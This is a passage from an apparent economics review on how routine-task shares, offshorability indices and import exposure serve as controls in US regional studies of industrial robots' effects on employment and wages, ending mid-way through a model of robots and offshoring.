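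An ordinary regression without an instrument gave only 15.0. Errors in measuring the share would produce such a gap, because they pull an ordinary estimate towards zero. A direct link between old industries and new businesses would also produce one, and the estimates alone are not enough to tell which is responsible.

Altindag and colleagues also calculated each industry's weight in their estimate. Insurance accounts for 16 per cent of the total and the top ten industries for 54 per cent, among them banking, coal mining, construction and two kinds of farming. The instrument therefore largely compares places that had insurers and banks with places that had farms and mines. The estimate keeps its size and significance without the top six industries. Without the top ten, the F-statistic falls to 3.9 and the estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

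When the routine share is only a control, a researcher can enter the predicted share directly. In a robot study, however, the predicted share and robot exposure both come from local industry mix, so they may be more closely correlated than robots and actual routine jobs are.

### What industry averages miss

Predicting occupations from industries assumes that an industry employs much the same mix of jobs everywhere. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, tested how well industry averages track the scores of individual workers. They used records of about 23 million periods of participation in the main US job-search and retraining programme between 2016 and 2023. Only about 1.2 per cent of the records gave a worker's occupation both before and after the programme, but many more gave the industry. Jacobs and Canedy therefore scored each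 industry by the average routine content of its occupations and compared these averages with workers' own scores where they had both.

The change in a worker's industry average explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in the change in the worker's own routine cognitive score, and only 2.7 per cent for routine manual work. When the industry average rose by one unit, the worker's own score rose by only about 0.25. Workers can change industry and still do routine work, as when a supermarket cashier becomes a hospital receptionist. They can also leave routine work without changing industry, as when a hospital receptionist trains as a nurse at the same hospital.

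These figures overstate the problem for regional measures because they concern changes in one person's job. A regional measure averages thousands of people, so individual departures from the industry average largely cancel out. The first-stage F-statistic of 81.8 in Altindag and colleagues confirms that industry mix predicts a zone's occupations. The records with full occupation codes may also come from unusually well-run local offices.

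Averaging does not help when local departures from an industry's national occupation mix follow a geographical pattern. If a carmaker keeps its engineers and accountants in one zone and its assembly lines in another, industry data give both zones the same routine share. This is a reason to use occupation data wherever a country's census or labour force survey provides them by region.

### Why the two measures overlap across regions

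Autor and Dorn's two measures have a correlation of 0.66 across commuting zones, so zones with many routine jobs tend to have many offshorable ones. Yet Blinder and Krueger found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work. Their survey, as Blinder explains, assessed each job in a random sample of US workers, so it compared jobs rather than places. Both results can be true, as an example with two invented regions of 100 workers each shows.

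| Type of job | Office region | Farming region | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and offshorable | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Routine only | 26 | 16 | 42 |
| Offshorable only | 26 | 16 | 42 |
| Neither | 34 | 64 | 98 |

Across all 200 workers, 30 per cent of routine jobs (18 of 60) and 30 per cent of other jobs (42 of 140) are offshorable. Knowing that a job is routine therefore does not help predict whether it could move abroad. But 40 per cent of the office region's jobs are routine and 40 per cent are offshorable, while each share is 20 per cent in the farming region.

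A zone can score high on both routine intensity and offshorability even when different workers hold the two kinds of job, because offices employ them side by side. An insurer's head office has claims clerks, whose work is routine, and programmers, whose work could be done from abroad. Blinder and Krueger found that more educated workers hold somewhat more offshorable jobs, which is consistent with this. A farming or mining area has few workers of either kind.

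The share of jobs that are routine averages 0.33 across zones, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether a worker's job is routine lies between zones. A strong correlation across zones is therefore compatible with no correlation across individual jobs.

The measures also contribute. Both scores subtract features of physical work, so drivers score low on both almost by design. Blinder and Krueger instead asked workers about short, repetitive tasks, without subtracting any job features.

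A correlation of 0.66 means that each control accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation in the other. In a regression on these two controls alone, the standard errors on both are about a third larger than if the two were unrelated, so it is harder to tell which of them explains a fall in employment. The overlap does little harm to the estimate for robots as long as the regression includes both controls.

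## Checking that the regional measures track computerisation and offshoring

A region's routine employment share is a useful control for office computing only if regions with a high share later adopted more computers and lost more routine jobs. Autor and Dorn tested this across 722 commuting zones between 1980 and 2005. The same test is harder to run for offshorability without counts of offshored jobs, so the evidence on that index is indirect.

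### Computers, routine jobs and service jobs

Autor and Dorn's tests all use the same basic regression:

ΔY_jt = a + b × RSH_jt + controls + e_jt

RSH_jt is zone j's routine share at the start of a period, and ΔY_jt is the change in an outcome over that period. If the share measures exposure to computing, the coefficient b should be positive when Y is computers per worker and negative when Y is the share of workers in routine jobs.

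The computer counts came from private surveys of firms. Banks have more computers per worker and employ more clerks than sawmills, wherever they are, so Autor and Dorn used counts adjusted for each workplace's industry and size. Zones with a higher routine share still adopted computers faster, and their routine employment fell more. The faster adoption is the most direct evidence that the share tracks computerisation. Because the counts cover personal computers, this evidence supports using the share as a control for office computing more than for programmable factory machines.

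Autor and Dorn also expected people without a college education who lost routine jobs to move into low-skill service work, such as cleaning and serving food, which computers could not do. So they used the growth in the share of non-college workers in service jobs as a third outcome. The estimate of b was 0.111 by ordinary least squares and 0.149 with the instrument based on 1950 industries.

In 1980, the routine share was 7.1 points higher in the zone at the 80th percentile than in the zone at the 20th. Multiplied by 0.111, this gap means the service share should have grown 0.8 points more per decade in the more routine zone. With the instrument, the difference is 1.1 points per decade. If the gap in routine share had stayed the same for 25 years, the difference in service share growth would have added up to between 2 and 2.6 points.

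Service jobs are a weaker check than computers. Anything that removes middle-wage work, including a factory closure, could push people into them.

### Both indices in one regression

When Autor and Dorn replaced the routine share with average offshorability in the service-job regression, the offshorability coefficient was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.005. When they included both measures, it fell to −0.005, while the routine share's coefficient was 0.164. Zones with more offshorable jobs thus seem to have gained service jobs only because they also had many routine jobs.

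The two effects are similar in size per standard deviation, at 0.7 percentage points per decade for offshorability alone and about 0.7 (4 × 0.164) for the routine share. The 95 per cent confidence interval for offshorability alone runs from −0.3 to 1.7 points, which does not rule out a substantial effect.

Offshoring may have mattered little. This would be consistent with Goos and colleagues' European estimates, in which offshorability had no detectable average effect once the regression included RTI. Alternatively, the index may be a poor proxy for offshoring, especially of factory work.

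Studies of actual offshoring support the second reading for manufacturing. Naked Capitalism's *A New Assessment of the Role of Offshoring in the Decline* (2019), a reposted VoxEU column, uses data on US multinationals and concludes that they were a key driver of manufacturing job losses. Manufacturing lost a third of its jobs between 1990 and 2011, but the fall alone doesn't show that offshoring was the cause, because manufacturing's share of US employment had been declining since the 1950s, long before offshoring became a trend (Oldenski 2019).

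For office work, the evidence suggests that offshoring has modest effects. In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2019) found that among white-collar workers exposed to service offshoring, moves into unemployment rose by 0.9 percentage points, which they call large, and earnings fell by 2.3 per cent for those who stayed in their occupation. An index that separated exposed from unexposed regions well should pick up some of this. A coefficient near zero on the average score is therefore weak evidence that offshoring had no effect.

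### Chinese imports and routine work compared

Trade with China offers a useful comparison because customs data record it directly. Autor and colleagues put import competition and the routine share in the same regression. They measured a zone's exposure to imports as:

ΔIPW_j = Σ_i (L_ij ÷ L_i) × (ΔM_i ÷ L_j)

ΔM_i is the growth in US imports from China in industry i, L_ij is the zone's employment in that industry, L_i is the industry's national employment and L_j is the zone's total employment. Suppose furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion, and a zone has 2 per cent of the country's furniture workers and 50,000 workers in total. The formula assigns the zone $200 million of imports, or $4,000 per worker.

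A boom in American demand for furniture would raise both imports and jobs, hiding some of the damage from import competition. Autor and colleagues therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as an instrument. The estimated effect of $1,000 of imports per worker on the employment rate is −0.12 percentage points without the instrument and −0.83 with it.

The estimates cover 1990–2000 and 2000–07 together and control for, among other things, the manufacturing share of employment and the share of college-educated residents. The table shows the change per decade in the percentage of people aged 16 to 64 in each situation, with standard errors in brackets.

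| Outcome | One more point of routine share | $1,000 more imports per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | −0.21 (0.25) | −0.83 (0.22) |
| Unemployed | −0.01 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.05) |
| Outside the labour force | 0.21 (0.19) | 0.65 (0.19) |
| In abstract occupations | 0.15 (0.12) | −0.14 (0.09) |
| In routine occupations | −0.36 (0.12) | −0.48 (0.08) |
| In manual occupations | 0.01 (0.06) | −0.22 (0.08) |

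Imports reduced employment in all three kinds of occupation, although the estimate for abstract jobs is not significant. A higher routine share clearly reduced employment only in routine jobs, as expected if the share measures exposure to computers. The routine share was about 3.7 points higher in the zone at the 75th percentile than in the zone at the 25th, so routine employment fell by about 1.3 points more per decade there.

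Autor and colleagues conclude that routine specialisation had a largely neutral effect on total employment, but their estimate is too imprecise to establish that the effect was zero. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.3 per point of routine share. For a 3.7-point difference in routine share, the central estimate of −0.21 implies a loss of 0.8 points of employment per decade, close to the 0.9 points for a typical gap in import exposure of $1,100. The two results differ mostly in precision. The routine estimate also depends on the specification, and was only −0.05 when the regression left out imports.

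The average also combines different effects for men and women. For each extra point of routine share, women's employment rate fell by 0.49 points (standard error 0.20), while men's rose by a statistically insignificant 0.10. Men lost 0.32 points of routine work but gained 0.35 points of abstract work, whereas women lost 0.44 points of routine work and gained no abstract work. Leaving out the routine share is therefore a bigger problem for a study of robots and women's employment than for one that looks only at men.

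Import competition affected whole industries rather than particular occupations. Manufacturing employment fell by 0.50 points per $1,000 of imports, of which production workers accounted for 0.24 points and managers, professionals and technicians for 0.20. Computerisation changed which occupations an industry employed, so the routine share cannot serve as a proxy for import competition, and a regression needs a separate control for each.

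### The shift from factories to offices

Autor and colleagues calculated separate routine shares for manufacturing and the rest of the economy, which were only weakly correlated across zones (0.18 in 1990 and 0.13 in 2000). They then estimated the effect of each share on routine jobs in its own sector, decade by decade, and added the 1980s, when Chinese imports were still small.

| Effect of one more point of the sector's routine share on employment in | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–07 |
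|---|---|---|---|
| Production jobs in manufacturing | −0.094 (0.028) | −0.068 (0.031) | 0.017 (0.038) |
| Clerical and sales jobs in manufacturing | −0.036 (0.010) | −0.027 (0.010) | −0.038 (0.014) |
| Routine jobs outside manufacturing | −0.077 (0.021) | −0.183 (0.041) | −0.282 (0.057) |

The link with factory production jobs weakened and then disappeared, while the link with routine jobs outside manufacturing almost quadrupled. Autor and colleagues infer that most of the effect of computers on factory work had occurred by 2000, and that the effect then shifted to information processing in services. The age of the 1977 occupation scores could also explain part of the weakening.

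On either explanation, a single coefficient on the routine share for 1990 to 2007 averages effects that changed a lot. Researchers can interact the share with a dummy variable for each period so that the coefficient can differ by decade. They can also enter the manufacturing and non-manufacturing shares separately. After 2000 neither step would do much to control for factory automation, because the manufacturing share no longer predicted the loss of production jobs.

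### Where the two exposures fall on the map

A regression could hardly separate the effects of import competition and routine work if both were concentrated in the same zones. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) mapped both in *The Geography of Trade and Technology Shocks in the United States* and found that the population-weighted correlation between the routine share and import exposure was −0.02 in the 1990s and 0.01 from 2000 to 2007.

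Import exposure was concentrated in places that made furniture, toys, clothes and shoes, many of them in states such as Tennessee, Mississippi and North Carolina. Imports per worker grew by $4,000 a decade in the East South Central states, which include Tennessee and Mississippi, and by $620 in the Mountain states. Routine work was spread more evenly and was common both in industrial cities such as Detroit and Cleveland and in office centres such as New York and Dallas. Its average share differed by less than 5 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the nine census divisions.

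The job mix of the most exposed quarter of zones shows the contrast. The figures are percentages of working-age people.

| Employed in | All zones | Top quarter by routine share | Top quarter by import exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 11.8 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Abstract occupations | 20.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 |
| Routine clerical and sales occupations | 14.1 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| Routine production occupations | 7.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
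| Manual occupations | 26.1 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The two measures are harder to separate when zones are not weighted by population. About 9 per cent of zones were in the top quarter on both measures and 14 per cent were in the bottom quarter on both, compared with about 6 per cent in each group expected by chance. The unweighted correlation was 0.21 in 1990 and 0.31 in 2000, because many sparsely populated rural zones have little of either exposure.

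The routine share has a low correlation with imports of Chinese goods, but its correlation with the offshorability index is 0.66.

### What happened to the offshorable jobs

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) used census survey data for 414 occupations to test whether those that Blinder's 2007 ranking scored as more offshorable grew more slowly over the following decade. Ozimek found no significant relationship, with or without weighting occupations by size. Excluding the occupations that Blinder had considered impossible to offshore did not change the result.

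Of the 26 "highly offshorable" occupations in Ozimek's data, 15 gained jobs and 11 lost them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Those 11 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs combined over ten years. Data-entry work declined, as Blinder expected, while the number of actuaries kept growing.

Blinder's offshorability scores did predict growth in working from home. The share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 per cent in 2000 to 5.2 per cent in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations he rated most offshorable. Blinder acknowledged to the New York Times, in a remark reprinted by Governing, that the mistake was to expect the gap in labour costs to push the work to India "rather than to South Dakota".

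Ozimek worked for Upwork, an online freelance marketplace that benefits from the growth of remote work, but others can repeat the test because it uses public data and published scores. Its main weakness is that it measures net job growth, not offshoring. For example, demand for programmers may have grown so fast that employers hired both at home and abroad, and the occupation would then look safe even though many jobs had gone overseas. Blinder had also expected only a fraction of the offshorable jobs to move.

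Even so, the result weakens the case for using the index as a control in studies of the years after 2007. A region with a high score had many jobs that could be done outside the office, and a growing number of them moved to workers' homes, which could be in another American region. If employers moved work from New York to South Dakota, the offshorability score would be associated with job losses in New York and gains in South Dakota, even though offshoring caused neither.

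### The objection from wages

Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, dispute the wider claim that the decline of routine jobs explains wage inequality. They point out that middle-wage occupations have been shrinking steadily since at least 1950. They argue that this trend cannot explain why inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s, or why the gap between middle and low wages widened sharply in the 1980s and then stopped widening.

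They also tested each step of the argument separately. If computers shift demand between occupations, pay should rise in the occupations that gain employment. Changes in employment explained about 1 per cent of the variation in pay growth across occupations in the 1980s and less than 1 per cent in the 1990s. From 2000 to 2007 the relationship was negative, though not significant.

Most of the rise in wage inequality was among people in the same occupation. Differences between more than 250 detailed occupations accounted for 33 per cent of the growth in the variance of men's wages between 1989 and 2000, and 17 per cent between 2000 and 2007. For women, they accounted for 6 and 10 per cent.

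Two of their criticisms apply directly to Autor and Dorn's test with service jobs. The first is that service workers' wages grew mainly in the late 1990s, before most of the growth in their share of employment. The second is that the outcome Autor and Dorn measure, the share of non-college workers in service jobs, can rise without any new service jobs. Workers with a high-school education or less fell from 58.4 per cent of the workforce in 1979 to 38.9 per cent in 2007. If those in service jobs had made up 9 per cent of the whole workforce in both years, the share of less-educated workers in service jobs would still have risen from 15 to 23 per cent.

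This arithmetic weakens the evidence from the national trend more than the evidence from comparing zones. It would bias the estimate of 0.111 only if the less-educated workforce had shrunk faster in the zones with more routine work. That is possible because many of those zones are large cities that attract graduates, which is a good reason to control for changes in local education.

Autor accepted part of the criticism in his reply, a 2014 conference paper. According to Mishel's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, Autor now argued that computers had reshaped employment but would not normally polarise wages "except in tight labor markets". One reason is that most people can do low-skill service work, so when displaced clerks compete for it, employment in those jobs can grow without pay rising. Mishel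 answers that this does not explain why inequality grew so much within occupations.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, reach a different answer by comparing groups of workers instead of occupations. They find that the relative wage declines of groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries account for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades. The two findings can both hold. If a machine operator loses a job and becomes a cleaner, the operator's group loses pay, but the average wage of the remaining operators need not fall. The share of wage changes that routine work explains therefore depends heavily on whether researchers compare groups of workers or occupations.

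The dispute matters most for controls in wage regressions. A routine share can predict the loss of clerical jobs in a zone and still account for little of the change in pay there, so it protects a robot coefficient from confounding less well in a wage regression than in an employment regression. Firpo and colleagues found that technology and offshorability both contributed to men's wage inequality in the 1990s, but their finding concerns the returns to tasks and does not show that regional averages of the scores capture changes in those returns.

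### Evidence after 2010

The two studies of commuting zones end in 2005 and 2007, and later evidence suggests that employment patterns have changed. According to the Economic Policy Institute, Autor's own update shows that between 1999 and 2007 low-wage occupations expanded, the middle shrank, and the top fifth did not grow. The pattern from 2007 to 2012 was similar, with slight growth at the top. Hunt and Nunn, in *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality, and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, sorted individual workers by real hourly wage instead of by occupation. They found that since 1973 the share earning middle wages had fallen and the share earning high wages had risen strongly, but the share earning low wages had declined slightly.

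These two results weaken the case for using growth in low-wage service work to validate the routine share in recent data, but they do not show that the share has stopped predicting the loss of routine jobs. Middle-paid occupations continued to shrink, as expected if the measure still works. A researcher whose robot study runs into the 2010s can repeat Autor and Dorn's more direct test on the study's own zones and years by regressing the change in routine employment on the routine share at the start of the period. If the coefficient is close to zero, the share is controlling for little of the computerisation that took place.

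## Adding the measures to a robot study of US regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect of robots on US employment several times, adding controls each time, which shows how much each group of controls matters. Adding the routine employment share and exposure to Chinese imports barely changed the result. One more robot per thousand workers went with a fall in the employment rate of 0.434 percentage points before this step and 0.448 points after it. A much simpler control, the share of workers in textiles, paper and printing, changed the estimate roughly ten times as much.

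### Measuring exposure to robots

Nobody counts the robots in each commuting zone. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, surveys robot suppliers and reports the number of robots by country for 19 broad industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. Its industry figures for the United States begin only in 2004. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured how quickly each industry adopted robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robot adoption. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern of adoption might be uninformative about American industries.

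For each industry i, they averaged the following over the five countries:

APR_i = (M_i,2007 − M_i,1993) ÷ L_i,1990 − g_i × (M_i,1993 ÷ L_i,1990)

APR is the adjusted penetration of robots, M is the number of robots, L is the number of workers in thousands and g is the growth of the industry's output between 1993 and 2007. The second term removes the robots that an industry would have bought because it was growing. An industry with 100,000 workers in 1990 whose robots rose from 1,000 in 1993 to 3,000 in 2007 gained 20 robots per thousand workers. If its output grew by 50 per cent, the adjustment is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which leaves an APR of 15. In practice the adjustment hardly matters, since the unadjusted increase accounts for 96 per cent of the differences between industries.

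A zone's exposure is the average APR of its industries, weighted by their shares of local employment in 1970:

Exposure_c = Σ_i ℓ_ci,1970 × APR_i

A hypothetical zone with 10 per cent of its workers in the industry above, 20 per cent in an industry with an APR of 2 and the rest in industries without robots would have an exposure of 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 robots per thousand workers. The 1970 shares cannot reflect early robot purchases, and serve the same purpose as the 1950 industry mix that Autor and Dorn used to predict the routine share.

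Exposure in Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile of zones, was about one robot per thousand workers higher than in Omaha, at the 25th. Detroit's was about nine robots per thousand workers higher than West Palm Beach's. Exposure is a prediction, so Acemoglu and Restrepo checked it against the location of robot integrators, the companies that install and program robots. Zones with higher exposure had more integrators.

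### The regression, column by column

The basic regression covers the 722 zones of the mainland United States:

ΔY_c = a + β × Exposure_c + controls + e_c

ΔY is the change from 1990 to 2007 in either private-sector employment as a percentage of the population or the logarithm of hourly wages. Stopping in 2007 keeps the Great Recession out of the results. For wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared people of the same sex, age group, education and race, since average pay in a zone can rise just because low-paid workers lose their jobs. They scaled all changes to 14 years to match the robot data and weighted zones by population.

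The table shows β after each step, with standard errors in brackets. A wage coefficient of −0.884 means that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with wages about 0.88 per cent lower.

| Controls in the regression | Employment rate (percentage points) | Hourly wages (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Census division only | −0.445 (0.094) | −1.220 (0.163) |
| Adding population, age, sex, education and race | −0.414 (0.076) | −1.017 (0.126) |
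| Adding industry shares | −0.434 (0.057) | −0.874 (0.134) |
| Adding Chinese imports and the routine share | −0.448 (0.059) | −0.884 (0.132) |
| The same, without the 1 per cent most exposed zones | −0.572 (0.138) | −0.779 (0.274) |
| The same, without population weights | −0.516 (0.118) | −0.932 (0.205) |

The industry shares are the shares of workers in manufacturing and in light manufacturing, and the share of manufacturing workers who are women. Adding controls reduced the wage estimate by more than a quarter, but nearly all of that change came before the routine share was added. The last pair of controls raised the share of the variation in employment changes that the regression explains only from 66 to 67 per cent.

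These coefficients use the European measure of exposure. To express the effect per American robot, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the European measure as an instrument for American adoption. One more robot on the European scale predicts 1.15 more on the American one, so the employment effect becomes −0.448 ÷ 1.15 = −0.39, or about six jobs lost per robot in the affected zone relative to other zones. Their national estimate is lower, at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, because cheaper goods and higher profits also benefit other zones.

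The controls made equally little difference in other periods. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the instrumental-variable estimates for 1990–2014, 2000–07 and 2000–14. Each time, adding controls for Chinese imports and the routine share made the employment estimate more negative by about 0.01.

### What leaving out a control does

The omitted-variable bias formula gives the size of the distortion that an omitted influence, such as office software, causes in the robot coefficient:

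β_short = β_long + γ × δ

β_short is the robot coefficient without the control and β_long is the coefficient with it. γ is the control's own effect on the outcome, holding robots fixed. δ is the slope from a regression of the control on robot exposure, which measures how much more of it a zone has for each extra robot. If the regression contains other controls, both γ and δ are what remains after allowing for them.

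In the invented example below, the true effect of one more robot per thousand workers is to lower the employment rate by 0.40 points, and the true effect of one more percentage point of routine share is to lower it by 0.20 points.

| Extra routine share per extra robot (δ) | Distortion (γ × δ) | Robot coefficient without the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 points | −0.02 | −0.42 |
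| 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| −1 point | +0.20 | −0.20 |

In the last row, zones with more robots have less routine work, so leaving out the routine share halves the estimated damage from robots.

The 2017 working paper version of the study has real numbers for the same calculation. There, Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for Mexican imports and for offshoring, which they measured by imported intermediate inputs rather than by the offshorability of occupations. They added the controls one at a time. The last column gives each control's coefficient in the full regression.

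| Control added | Robot coefficient after adding it | The control's own coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Industry shares | −0.769 (0.185) | −0.232 (0.051) per point of manufacturing share |
| Chinese imports | −0.785 (0.184) | −0.095 (0.060) |
| Mexican imports | −0.777 (0.189) | 0.012 (0.028) |
| Offshoring of inputs | −0.775 (0.187) | 0.209 (1.362) |
| Routine share | −0.751 (0.166) | −0.187 (0.058) per point of routine share |

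The working paper's robot coefficients are larger than the published study's mainly because the scale is different. The working paper measured exposure by the 30th percentile of robot use among nine European countries, and one more robot on that scale predicts about two more in the United States. The two versions give almost the same employment effect per robot in the United States, −0.37 and −0.39.

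The routine share had a clear effect of its own. A routine share 7 percentage points higher, about the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles of zones in 1980, went with 1.3 points less employment growth. Yet adding the routine share to the regression moved the robot coefficient by only 0.024. Dividing 0.024 by the routine share's effect per percentage point, 0.187, gives δ, so among zones that were alike on the other controls, one more robot per thousand workers went with only about 0.13 percentage points more routine work. Because this link is so weak, the routine share would need an effect on employment roughly thirty times as large to account for the whole robot coefficient.

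Offshoring of inputs had no detectable effect on employment, and adding it changed the robot coefficient by 0.002. But the standard error of the offshoring estimate is so large that the regression provides little evidence on whether offshoring reduced employment.

A small net change can also result from changes that partly offset each other. The robot coefficient moved from −0.769 to −0.751 overall, but adding Chinese imports made it 0.016 more negative, while the other three controls together made it 0.034 less negative. These contributions depend on the order in which the controls are added, so they are only a rough guide to the importance of each.

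### Why robots and routine jobs were nearly unrelated

Robots went mainly into a few kinds of heavy manufacturing. Car making, plastics and chemicals, and metal products each gained more than 7.5 robots per thousand workers, while textiles, paper and printing gained few. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared this pattern with the other main changes that affected American industries.

| Correlation of robot adoption with | All 19 industries | The 13 manufacturing industries |
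|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Offshorability of tasks | −0.26 | −0.41 |
| Offshoring of inputs | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| Growth of Chinese imports | 0.15 | −0.39 |
| Growth of Mexican imports | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Growth of total capital | −0.37 | 0.22 |
| Growth of IT capital | −0.17 | 0.23 |

The offshorability measure here is Autor and Dorn's index, which is negatively correlated with robot adoption. If offshorable work lost jobs for reasons other than robots, regions with more robots would tend to have had fewer of those losses. A regression that left out the index would then make robots look less harmful than they were.

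Robot exposure is more strongly correlated with routine work across regions than across industries. In the working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo report a correlation of 0.28 between a commuting zone's robot exposure and its share of routine jobs, which falls to 0.11 after controlling for demographics and industry shares. With the same controls, the correlation between robot exposure and offshoring of inputs falls from 0.054 to −0.002. Factory zones probably explain most of the drop for routine jobs, because they have both more robots and more production workers in routine occupations. The manufacturing share accounts for much of what these zones have in common, so the routine share explains less once the manufacturing share is included. Adding the routine share before the industry shares would probably have changed the robot coefficient more.

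Mexican imports had the strongest correlation with robots, at 0.43 before controls and 0.26 after. Adding them barely changed the result because their own effect on employment was close to zero. Routine work, by contrast, clearly reduced employment but had little connection with robots.

The published regressions leave out offshoring and Mexican imports, but Acemoglu and Restrepo added both in a separate check, along with exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. This time they measured offshoring by the offshorability of tasks, and the robot estimates were again similar. This result is less reassuring for offshoring than for office computing, because the offshorability index is a doubtful measure for factory work, and a poor measure would also leave the robot coefficient unchanged.

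### The control that did matter

Light manufacturing in this study means textiles (including clothing) and paper, publishing and printing. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that leaving its share out of the regression made the employment estimates about 30 per cent smaller. That would shrink the main estimate from −0.448 to roughly −0.31.

Light manufacturing was shrinking, so zones that depended on it lost jobs, which makes γ negative. Those zones also bought few robots, which makes δ negative. The product γδ is therefore positive, at about 0.13. Without the control, the regression partly compares zones with many robots to mill and printing towns that were losing jobs for other reasons, so robots look less harmful.

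Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the decline of these two industries mostly to Chinese imports, offshoring and the rise of digital media. The offshorability index and the routine share are meant to capture two of those influences, offshoring and computing. The two industries' employment share seems to have captured them better, perhaps because clothing workers and printers suffered because of their industry rather than their occupation. An occupation-based score is the same for a machine operator in a clothing factory and one in a food factory, although their prospects in the 1990s were very different.

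This control makes the estimated effect larger, and a sceptic could object that researchers can usually find some control that does so. However, the estimates remain negative and statistically significant without it. Acemoglu and Restrepo also used the lasso, a statistical procedure that picks controls from a long list and penalises each addition, so that it keeps only variables with real predictive power. The lasso chose controls very similar to theirs and gave similar estimates.

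Industry controls sometimes reduce the estimated harm from robots. In a separate comparison of the 19 industries, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 2.7 per cent fall in an industry's total wage bill. Controlling for manufacturing, light manufacturing and Chinese imports cut the fall to 0.9 per cent. Robots are concentrated in manufacturing, which was declining relative to services anyway, so the estimate without controls included some of that decline.

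### Computers and capital measured directly

The routine share only predicts exposure to computers, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for actual investment. They averaged the growth of IT capital across each zone's industries, as they had done for robots. They did the same for total capital and, in a third check, for industry output measured as value added.

| Extra control | Robot coefficient, employment | The control's own coefficient, employment | Robot coefficient, wages | The control's own coefficient, wages |
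|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.448 (0.059) | – | −0.884 (0.132) | – |
| Total capital | −0.435 (0.056) | 0.025 (0.020) | −0.822 (0.137) | 0.116 (0.033) |
| IT capital | −0.445 (0.058) | 0.006 (0.009) | −0.854 (0.135) | 0.067 (0.017) |
| Value added | −0.483 (0.061) | 0.060 (0.013) | −0.903 (0.133) | 0.034 (0.021) |

None of the three changed the robot estimates much. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts the difference in sign between robots and capital. Robots take over tasks people used to do, which can lower the demand for labour, whereas other kinds of capital make workers more productive without replacing them.

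IT capital averaged over industries shares a weakness with the routine share's instrument, since it assumes that an industry invests equally everywhere. For the working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a more direct measure from a private survey of computers at individual workplaces, with about 122,000 observations in 1990 and 473,000 in 2006. After the usual controls, growth in computers per worker in a zone was correlated at −0.03 with robot exposure. Controlling for it also left the robot estimates almost unchanged.

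The routine share was associated with lower employment, while IT capital and computer counts were associated with no change or with gains. One explanation is that the share identifies zones with many workers whom software could replace, whereas IT capital also includes computers that help engineers, nurses and sales staff do more. Neither kind of measure represents all the effects of computing, which is a reason to control for both.

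The pattern of losses also suggests that the robot coefficient does not mostly reflect office automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest losses among machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. One more robot per thousand workers lowered men's employment rate by 0.57 percentage points and women's by 0.34. By contrast, Autor and colleagues found that a higher routine share reduced women's employment and left men's roughly unchanged. If the robot coefficient mostly reflected software, the losses should have been larger for women.

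### The weight of the car industry

The car industry uses 38 per cent of existing robots, and its share of local employment explains 67 per cent of the variation in exposure between zones. A shift-share estimate is a weighted average of separate estimates for each industry, and the weights show which industries the result depends on. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that the car industry's weight is between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the controls.

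The study therefore largely compares car-making zones with other zones. The main risk to its results is that something else affected car-making zones after 1990, such as parts suppliers moving to Mexico or carmakers losing sales to foreign brands. The routine share cannot account for either change, and an offshorability score based on customer contact and on-site work is unlikely to account for the first.

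Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by splitting exposure to robots into the car industry and all other industries. With the full controls, the employment coefficient was −0.459 (standard error 0.065) for the car industry and −0.370 (0.117) for other industries. The difference is not statistically significant, so the car industry alone does not account for the result. But the estimate for other industries is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.60 to −0.14. In the working paper, the same test with employment counts from business records gave an estimate for other industries over 1990–2007 that was negative but no longer significant.

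Two more checks address influences that the controls do not measure. Zones that later had high exposure to robots did not have unusual employment changes between 1970 and 1990, when the coefficient was 0.006 (0.070). Acemoglu and Restrepo also split the period at 2000 and allowed each zone its own steady trend, which changed the employment coefficient from −0.551 to −0.508. These checks are evidence against the explanation that car-making zones were already in long decline. They cannot exclude an influence that began in the 1990s and accelerated in the 2000s, as robot adoption in the car industry did.

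### When offshoring changes what robots do

Besides being a rival explanation for job losses, offshoring may change how many jobs robots eliminate, because a robot can replace a worker abroad instead of one at home. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2021) studied this possibility in *Robots, Offshoring and Welfare*, using a model and data on the same 722 zones.

In the model, workers in a rich country can perform every task. Workers in a poorer country can perform a share λ of the tasks, and robots can perform a share κ. The number ξ is the probability that a task robots can perform is also one that firms can offshore. If robots are cheaper than workers in both countries, the shares of tasks left for people are:

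Home workers: (1 − λ) − κ(1 − ξ)

Foreign workers: λ − κξ

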